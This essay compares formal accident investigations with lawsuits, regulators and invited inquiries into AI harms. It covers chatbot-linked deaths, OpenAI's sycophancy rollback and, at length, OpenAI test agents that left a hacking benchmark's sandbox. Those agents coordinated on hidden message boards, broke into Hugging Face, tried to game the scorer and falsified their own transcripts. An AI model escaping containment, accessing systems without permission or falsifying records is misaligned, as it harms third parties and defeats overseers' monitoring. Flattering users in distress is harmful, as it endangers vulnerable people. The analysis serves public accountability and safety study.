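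Adam Raine, a high school student in California, was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. They allege that ChatGPT isolated their son, validated his harmful thoughts over several months and guided him toward his death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

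OpenAI denies responsibility. In its formal answer that November, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk of suicide before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. None of this rules out the parents' account, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then continue a harmful conversation.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. The company acknowledged that they worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. An accident investigator would want to know how long a conversation has to be before this happens, how many users have conversations that long, and when the company first noticed. The lawsuit may produce answers, but only if the parents' lawyers ask for them and they come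 out in open court.

### Chat logs as evidence

The Raines found the conversations on their son's phone after he died. Unlike the NTSB in Tempe, they did not have to rely on the developer's logs, because a chatbot's user has a word-for-word copy of its replies.

But a chat log does not show why the model answered as it did. The company holds the information that might, such as which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, what it had stored about the user, and whether an automated filter had flagged the messages. The log also does not record what the user was going through outside the chat.

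Lawyers can also quote a chat log selectively. OpenAI said the Raines' complaint did this, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. The seal protected the dead teenager's privacy but prevented the public from judging whether the complaint was fair. An independent investigator could have read everything and published an account without the private details.

### Is a chatbot a product?

The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims. Four accuse OpenAI of a defective design or a failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defect even if it was careful, but to prove negligence the family has to show that OpenAI was careless. The other three claims are for wrongful death, for what Adam himself suffered, and for violating California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a court can order a company to change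 its practices.

The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But strict liability covers only products, and courts have generally not treated ideas as products. Someone who follows bad advice in a book, for example, usually cannot sue the publisher for selling a defective book.

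The best-known ruling on this question came in Garcia's case in May 2025. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit and treated the Character.AI app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the app was defective or had harmed anyone. It also does not bind other courts.

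The distinction between an app's design and its ideas is easy to apply to a missing age check, but much harder to apply to a chatbot that agrees with whatever a distressed user writes. The company could say that agreement is a kind of expression, and that punishing it comes close to regulating speech. The families could reply that the tendency to agree comes from training, which the company controls and can measure. OpenAI's account of a bad ChatGPT update in April 2025 supports the families on this point, because the company described excessive agreement as a mistake in training and removed it by restoring an earlier version of the model.

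### Where the cases stand

In January 2026, Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle, and the court dismissed her lawsuit, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases, Duffy reported. A settlement gives a family compensation without the risk of losing at trial, but it also meant that no jury decided whether Character.AI's design was defective or had contributed to Sewell's death.

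The Raines' case is still going and appears not to have reached trial. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among the cases. The plaintiffs variously allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened users' mental health.

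Because the cases are coordinated, one judge handles the questions they share, including what OpenAI must hand over. This brings the litigation somewhat closer to an inquiry into general causes, since a pattern across twelve users is better evidence about a model than one user's history. But each plaintiff still has to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular harm, which is difficult when a person's own decision comes between the chatbot's words and the injury.

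The coordinated proceeding does not cover every lawsuit. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI, one in state court and the other in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state case. The judge let it proceed in April 2026 and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law, Courthouse News reported. Two courts may therefore hear much of the same evidence.

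### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's violent conversations, according to The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some employees thought the conversations showed real intent to commit violence, and several urged senior managers to tell the police. The company decided her activity did not meet its threshold for doing so. She set up a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after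 the shooting. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account.

OpenAI needed some threshold for reporting users, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and many of those who write about violence are working on a story or venting. Reporting all of them would expose innocent people to the police and make the serious cases harder to find. Investigators could find out whether this threshold was reasonable by asking how many accounts OpenAI had banned for similar conversations, how many of those it had reported, and why a banned user could open another account.

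Within two weeks, the Canadian government had summoned OpenAI's safety officials to explain why the company hadn't told the police, according to The Wire Report's *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report* (2026). After Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, spoke to Altman, OpenAI agreed to strengthen its criteria for referring users to the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reported that the company also agreed to include Canadian mental-health and legal experts in the office that assesses threats. OpenAI made these commitments before any public body had established what went wrong.

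The closest thing to an NTSB investigation is a coroner's inquest, which British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced on March 3. An inquest jury in the province can recommend changes but cannot find anyone legally responsible. *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (Depner, 2026) reported that the inquest aims to prevent future deaths and will consider how the killer obtained guns. It will also examine how online platforms and AI companies share information with the police (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). The broad scope makes sense because OpenAI was only one of several organizations that might have noticed the danger. But Baidwan had not set a date when he announced the inquest, and a provincial coroner may struggle to get documents from a company in San Francisco.

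The province's privacy commissioner has already asked OpenAI about its policies and its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar, and the company did not comply, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The commissioner's office opened a formal investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the information in September. OpenAI then asked the British Columbia Supreme Court to review the order, as the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Newsroom* announced on October 27. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers, including the possibility that those answers influence people's behavior, so it comes closer to the question of cause than privacy inquiries usually do.

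Canadian regulators have completed one public investigation of ChatGPT, but it concerned privacy. The provincial office and three other privacy regulators began it in 2023 and released their findings in May 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that OpenAI had initially collected too much personal information from websites and licensed sources to train its models.

### The fight over the evidence

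Victims' families had meanwhile sued OpenAI in California, and witnesses filed 30 more suits around the beginning of September. The province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had caused these new suits by walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued later that month, and its attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

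OpenAI has filed dozens of motions asking the California court to dismiss the cases, Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). It also argues that the cases belong in Canada because the police, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causes are there, beyond the reach of a California subpoena, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

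That argument is reasonable because a California jury might otherwise hear a lot about ChatGPT and very little about missed warnings in British Columbia. But in British Columbia, OpenAI is in court to avoid giving its own documents to the privacy commissioner. Both positions may be legally sound, but if OpenAI won on both, it would be hard for anyone to examine all the evidence together.

The public first learned from the press what ChatGPT had written to the shooter. *Mother Jones* published two articles about the conversations in the fall of 2026, the first of which reported that the chatbot had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its own safeguards. The journalist was still trying to get answers from OpenAI in late September, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

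On December 3, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the chat logs be released on December 8. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and the province's privacy law as reasons to keep the logs sealed. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for them to be sealed, and that the province opposed sealing them. She withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives, which the plaintiffs had wanted to keep private.

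The order shows how much a court can make a company disclose, even when the company objects. But it came almost ten months after the shooting, whereas the NTSB published preliminary findings about two months after the Tempe crash.

### The FTC's questions

The main federal inquiry into chatbots in the United States began in September 2025. The FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children and teenagers. It used section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the agency demand written reports about a company's business without suspecting it of breaking the law. Among other things, the FTC asked how the companies:

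- make money from users' engagement
- process what users type and generate answers
- develop and approve characters
- test for harm before and after release, and try to reduce it
- tell users and parents about the risks
- enforce age limits and their other rules
- use and share personal information from conversations

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry. Its studies under section 6(b) can take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report on them in September 2024.

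The FTC's 2025 orders asked several chatbot companies about their general practices, whereas an accident investigation starts with one event and works outward, as the NTSB's did in Tempe. The FTC's approach could uncover weak testing at several companies at once, which a family suing one developer is unlikely to do, but it will not establish why ChatGPT answered Adam Raine as it did. The FTC could also ask a chatbot company about individual incidents, as NHTSA asked Waymo.

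The FTC can also use what it learns to bring a case, so a company has more reason to be guarded with it than with the NTSB.

### The Senate and the states

The week after the FTC announced its inquiry, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified to a Senate panel. A third parent, using the name Jane Doe, alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had exposed her son to sexual exploitation and manipulation, and said he was now living at a treatment center. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said he had invited several companies, including Meta. None of them testified. Insurance Journal reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn told Meta's executives to call her office or face a possible subpoena.

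The hearing probably influenced the companies somewhat. On the same day, OpenAI announced plans to predict which users were under 18, direct them to a different version of ChatGPT, and let parents set hours when their children could not use it. But the panel heard only one side's account of the deaths and made no findings about what caused them.

State governments have mostly responded by suing. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) announced separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints and many claims like those that state attorneys general had just settled with Meta. Two days later, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits, one of them over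 the death of a 15-year-old. An attorney general can demand documents that a family cannot afford to fight for, but a complaint contains only allegations, and no American state appears to have published findings from an inquiry into a chatbot death.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

The most detailed public account of a chatbot failure came from the developer, although it did not concern a particular death. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model had become excessively flattering, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains how the company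 thought this had happened.

OpenAI had combined several changes involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent training data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The feedback change affected reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, an automated process scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

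People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse. It also found that memory could increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The update then passed most of OpenAI's tests:

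- Automated tests on fixed sets of questions, which covered subjects such as math, coding and personality, generally looked good, but none of those required for a release specifically measured sycophancy.
- A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version.
- Safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health.
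- Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model thought it "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it measured users' approval. If people like flattery, a model trained partly on their approval will probably do well in such a trial.

OpenAI released the update because its numbers were good, despite its testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It also had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not part of its pre-release checks.

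By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over problems with the model's behavior even when other measurements were good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

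### The rollback and a vehicle recall

Waymo's school bus recall, later the same year, also concerned a software update that had made a product behave worse.

| | Waymo's school bus recall | OpenAI's rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | August 20, 2025 | April 24–25, 2025 |
| Remedy complete | November 17, 2025 | About April 29, 2025 |
| How outsiders noticed | Television video, then cameras on school buses | Users' own conversations |
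| Who chose the remedy | Waymo, which filed a recall after NHTSA asked about one | OpenAI |
| Duty to notify a regulator | Yes, once Waymo decided that there was a safety defect | None specific to such a fault |
| Size of the problem | 3,067 vehicles, with 12 citations linked to the defect | No count of harmful conversations or people harmed |
| Explanation of the cause | Short description of the software fault and how Waymo found it | Longer account of the training, the tests and the decision to release |
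| Outside check on the remedy | NHTSA opened a recall query | None |

OpenAI took about five days to undo its update, while Waymo took almost three months to finish its fix. A developer shouldn't leave a harmful model running while it fills in a recall form. OpenAI's explanation was also more informative in some ways, because the company admitted that it had released the model despite its testers' doubts, and Waymo's filing included nothing comparable.

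After the rollback, nobody outside OpenAI had to find out whether the update had harmed anyone, although the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. No regulator checked whether OpenAI kept its promises. At the time, no law required the company to report such an event, though California has since passed a reporting law for companion chatbots.

No one outside OpenAI was required to check whether the earlier version was safe enough either. Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the faulty update, so the version OpenAI restored was probably the one he had been using at the end of his life. This does not prove that the version contributed to his death, and OpenAI may not have known about the case when it restored the earlier model. But a regulator with the equivalent of a recall query could have asked whether that model had a milder form of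 the same fault. Instead, the Raines had to question the model's safety in a lawsuit four months later.

### What lawsuits can and cannot do

Courts, unlike accident investigators, can make a company pay a family. Lawyers can question executives and engineers under oath and test their explanations against internal messages. Nobody has cross-examined OpenAI about its account of the April update. Lawsuits can also influence products before a verdict. Character.AI stopped allowing open-ended conversations with users under 18 in November 2025, while Garcia's case was still pending, although regulators and politicians were also pressuring it.

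Litigation is a slow and haphazard way to find causes. Garcia's case lasted 15 months and ended without a finding. A death may never reach court if the family cannot unlock the person's phone, does not suspect the chatbot or cannot face years of litigation.

Even a trial might not explain much, because a jury decides whether the defendant is liable to the plaintiff. It could find that ChatGPT was defective without identifying which part of the training caused the defect or whether other companies' models share it. If OpenAI won because the Raines could not prove causation, the verdict would not show that ChatGPT's safeguards worked in long conversations.

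Settlements in chatbot cases are a problem mainly because nobody else is investigating. Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash in Tempe, but the NTSB continued its investigation for another 19 months. Garcia's settlement ended the only proceeding that might have explained how Character.AI's chatbot came to behave as she alleged.

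## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: an investigation by invitation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do it. After the chatbot deaths, families had to sue to see a developer's records. In this case, OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate, and they were reading the agents' records within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure, though OpenAI decided how much they could see.

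The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to break in and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. However, they exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied them with software, and got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

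OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customer data or products.

### Two months of warnings

The behavior began in training, about two months before the break-in. This timeline combines the technical report with the announcement that accompanied it, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

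| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents getting online without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Agent activity knocks out the software service; responders find that agents had gained administrator control and take it offline |
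| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI links them to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

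Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The alert on June 27 is the hardest to excuse. Responders found that day that agents were using the software service as a message board, yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not know about the board or understand its importance. They fixed the security flaws they had found and let the tests restart. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board, but the agents had a new one within days.

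OpenAI also used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not of the agents in these tests. Monitoring them might have prevented the break-in. The company says its current monitors would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Similarly, before the Tempe crash, Uber filmed its operators but rarely looked at the footage.

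The alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's own network, not Hugging Face. Agents had turned to that network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. While responding, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI might eventually have linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion anyway, but this was much easier because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, cut off the agents' access and gone public.

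### The terms of the inquiry

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a proposal on July 28 for how outsiders could investigate an incident of this kind, and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out the terms in unusual detail.

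OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions:

- which models took part, and what OpenAI used them for
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned about it
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had contributed to their behavior

Six of these resembled questions in METR's own proposal. OpenAI asked for the last one.

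The investigation excluded subjects at least as important as those it covered. The investigators could not examine how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation, its planned remedies, and the attack on OpenAI's network after July 13 were also out of scope.

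METR took no payment, as is its policy, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to analyze the evidence. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data. They also could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just broken into another company, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test how the model behaved under different conditions.

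OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them. Some of the others appear as paraphrases. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers can therefore learn whether a cut matters without learning what was cut, but they have to take the investigators' word for it.

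### From two days to six

The original plan was for two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, which are records of what each agent wrote, did and got back. It added about 200 more during the visit and, late on the final day, a full copy of the message board. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions from this material.

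They returned on August 5 and 6 and checked how complete the evidence was. They took a random sample of messages, picked out the ones about the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

OpenAI then collected almost 1,200 transcripts, including some the investigators already had, and invited the investigators back for August 15 and 16. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimated that this covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board during the week of the attack.

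The extra visits changed the findings, because the investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. If they had published after the first two days, they would have missed this and relied mostly on records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

OpenAI deserves credit for handing over evidence that made the incident look worse. But the investigators depended on its goodwill at each step. On August 3 they asked for broader data, and OpenAI chose to proceed without it because assembling it would take time. It supplied most of what they wanted after the second visit showed how much was missing. The NTSB apparently got Uber's data without a subpoena too, but Uber knew the board could issue one.

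### What the investigators found

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found and used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those two totals understate how readily the agents joined, because many had stopped running before the attack began or arrived later. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. More than 90 percent of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly.

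About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version of that model has safeguards that OpenAI had removed or reduced for the test.

Impossible tasks seem to have started the trouble. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, the specified flaw cannot be used to break in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task had plenty of time to look for a way to cheat and got no reward for giving up.

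Within hours, the agents found a way to generate the right flags. But they inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained a flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers mainly to try to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

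The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, typically on the grounds that the results would be useful to the other agents. Some declined, including one quoted in OpenAI's announcement that called the activity "clearly unethical."

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, showed clear signs of falsified entries. All the ones the investigators spotted were small tests. Where the agents gave a reason, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers. That is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but a record that can mislead a scorer could also mislead an investigator.

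### A suspect reading the evidence

The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They could not read them all themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They list this among the main limits of their work.

The first problem was ordinary unreliability. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together they produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. The investigators checked what they could but often had to accept the results.

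The investigators also worried about bias in the agents they used to analyze the transcripts. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The agent summarizing the transcript did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another agent to review the incident, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out and doubted they would have noticed.

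Some findings depend more on a model's judgment than others. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts with a simple text search for the message board's address, so the figure of about 1,200 participants does not depend much on a model. The investigators' account of why the agents acted as they did depends heavily on one. They argue that they had no practical alternative in the time available, which is true, but more people and more time would have reduced this reliance. For comparison, the NTSB spent 20 months investigating a single drive by one car.

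### What each report covers

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day METR and Redwood published the report of their inquiry. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the other was 91, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI drew on METR and Redwood's work, but they did not see its report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their inquiry.

| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
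|---|---|---|
| How the agents organized themselves and reasoned | In detail, for July 7–13 | More briefly |
| What they did inside Hugging Face | In outline | In detail |
| How the behavior arose in training | Out of scope | Yes, from the company's own reviews |
| The attack on OpenAI's network | Out of scope after July 13 | Yes |
| Whether safeguards would have stopped the attack | Out of scope | The company's own tests |
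| Why earlier warnings led to so little action | Out of scope | Dates and a general admission, with a review still under way |

Having two reports is useful because they partly disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions to the tasks. It also says that the agents' theories about scoring kept them going, but Wijk and colleagues consider this the main motive. The difference matters for prevention. A company that thinks its agents were stealing answers will hide the answers better, which would not stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to manipulate the scoring.

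The two reports conflict more sharply over the falsified records. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they guessed that a scoring model would have relied on the same kind of record. The two statements may be compatible if OpenAI's monitors use some other log, or if OpenAI was describing a different set of attempts, but neither report resolves the question.

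The last row of the table shows the biggest gap. On June 27, an employee advised that the test run could continue. An employee had seen the message board a month earlier, but the news did not reach the people who needed it. The public doesn't know what those employees understood, whether they had the authority to stop a run, or whether pressure to finish the tests played a part. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. Its technical report says some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its announcement says they "should have".

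In Tempe, the NTSB got its most useful findings by going beyond the operator to examine the company. Here, the outside inquiry was not allowed to examine the company's part. According to OpenAI (2026), the outside security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings of OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. But OpenAI's report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist the company's lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep experts' work confidential if someone sues. A party to an NTSB investigation could not withhold its findings on that ground.

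Hugging Face published a technical account in July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face's evidence was a valuable check on OpenAI's, much as the Austin school district's cameras were a check on Waymo. In an NTSB inquiry, Hugging Face could have been a party and worked alongside the investigators, but here its role was to publish a report that investigators could cite.

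### Is this a good precedent?

Wijk and colleagues think the investigation sets an excellent precedent, and there are good reasons to agree. No American agency could have done the same work as quickly, if at all. The investigators were on site eight days after OpenAI's disclosure and published four weeks later. They read the agents' raw reasoning, which developers seldom share, and understood it well enough to notice what was missing. OpenAI let them publish findings that embarrassed it, along with a long list of the inquiry's weaknesses. If other developers come to feel obliged to do at least this much after a serious incident, the public will know more than it does now.

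OpenAI chose its investigators. It could have picked a friendlier team or nobody at all, and it can still do so next time, which gives evaluators a reason to be tactful. The three investigators acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and they say this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

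The investigators were honest to say so, and there is no sign that they invented or suppressed a finding. But readers cannot tell which passages would have been different. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed emphasis and tone as well as making corrections. The NTSB's staff write their analysis without the companies, and they don't need Boeing's permission to investigate future crashes.

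The inquiry is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, fairly described it as incomplete and limited in scope, though the investigators had already said much the same. A developer could reasonably copy the arrangement to find out what its agents did, but it would be wrong to present the result as an independent investigation of the company.

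In the United States, no outsider is responsible for checking OpenAI's remedies, either. The company says it now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures address what went wrong on June 27 quite directly, but there is no equivalent of NHTSA's recall query to check whether OpenAI's staff actually pause their tests.

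### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic has disclosed that its model also got out of a test environment and reached three outside organizations.

OpenAI's agents also reached at least three outside parties, so that number is a poor basis for ranking the two companies. Besides reaching Hugging Face, the agents used an account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. A better comparison would look at what the agents did in each place, how long they went unnoticed and what warnings each company had. This would require someone to put the same questions to both companies, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of a wider pattern.

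There are signs of one. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have turned up in incidents involving other companies' agents. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) refers to reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behavior by agents. Many of those may be trivial, but the public has no way to tell which.

### Congress and the courts

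On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He called it "reckless" that the company had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew that agents had gone rogue, Solender and Curi reported. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its report. He sent the company 16 questions, with answers due by October 1, and asked for documents about the incident and its internal policies.

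The request for internal policies could cover the subjects that METR's agreement left out. But a Senate subcommittee is poorly equipped to analyze a thousand long transcripts, and its members have political reasons to emphasize some findings over others. Neither OpenAI's answers nor any findings from the investigation appear to have become public by early December.

On the same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman told both senators that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that week to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. None of these steps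 required anyone to investigate future incidents.

The executive branch seems to have done less in public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the AI leaders due to meet President Trump and the Speaker of the House on September 29, as calls for federal intervention grew. No federal agency appears to have announced an investigation of the break-in, whereas the European Commission could use its powers under the AI Act.

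Also on September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the suit relies on California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. LASST also argues that OpenAI's conduct was an unfair business practice, and it wants a court order against further unauthorized access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

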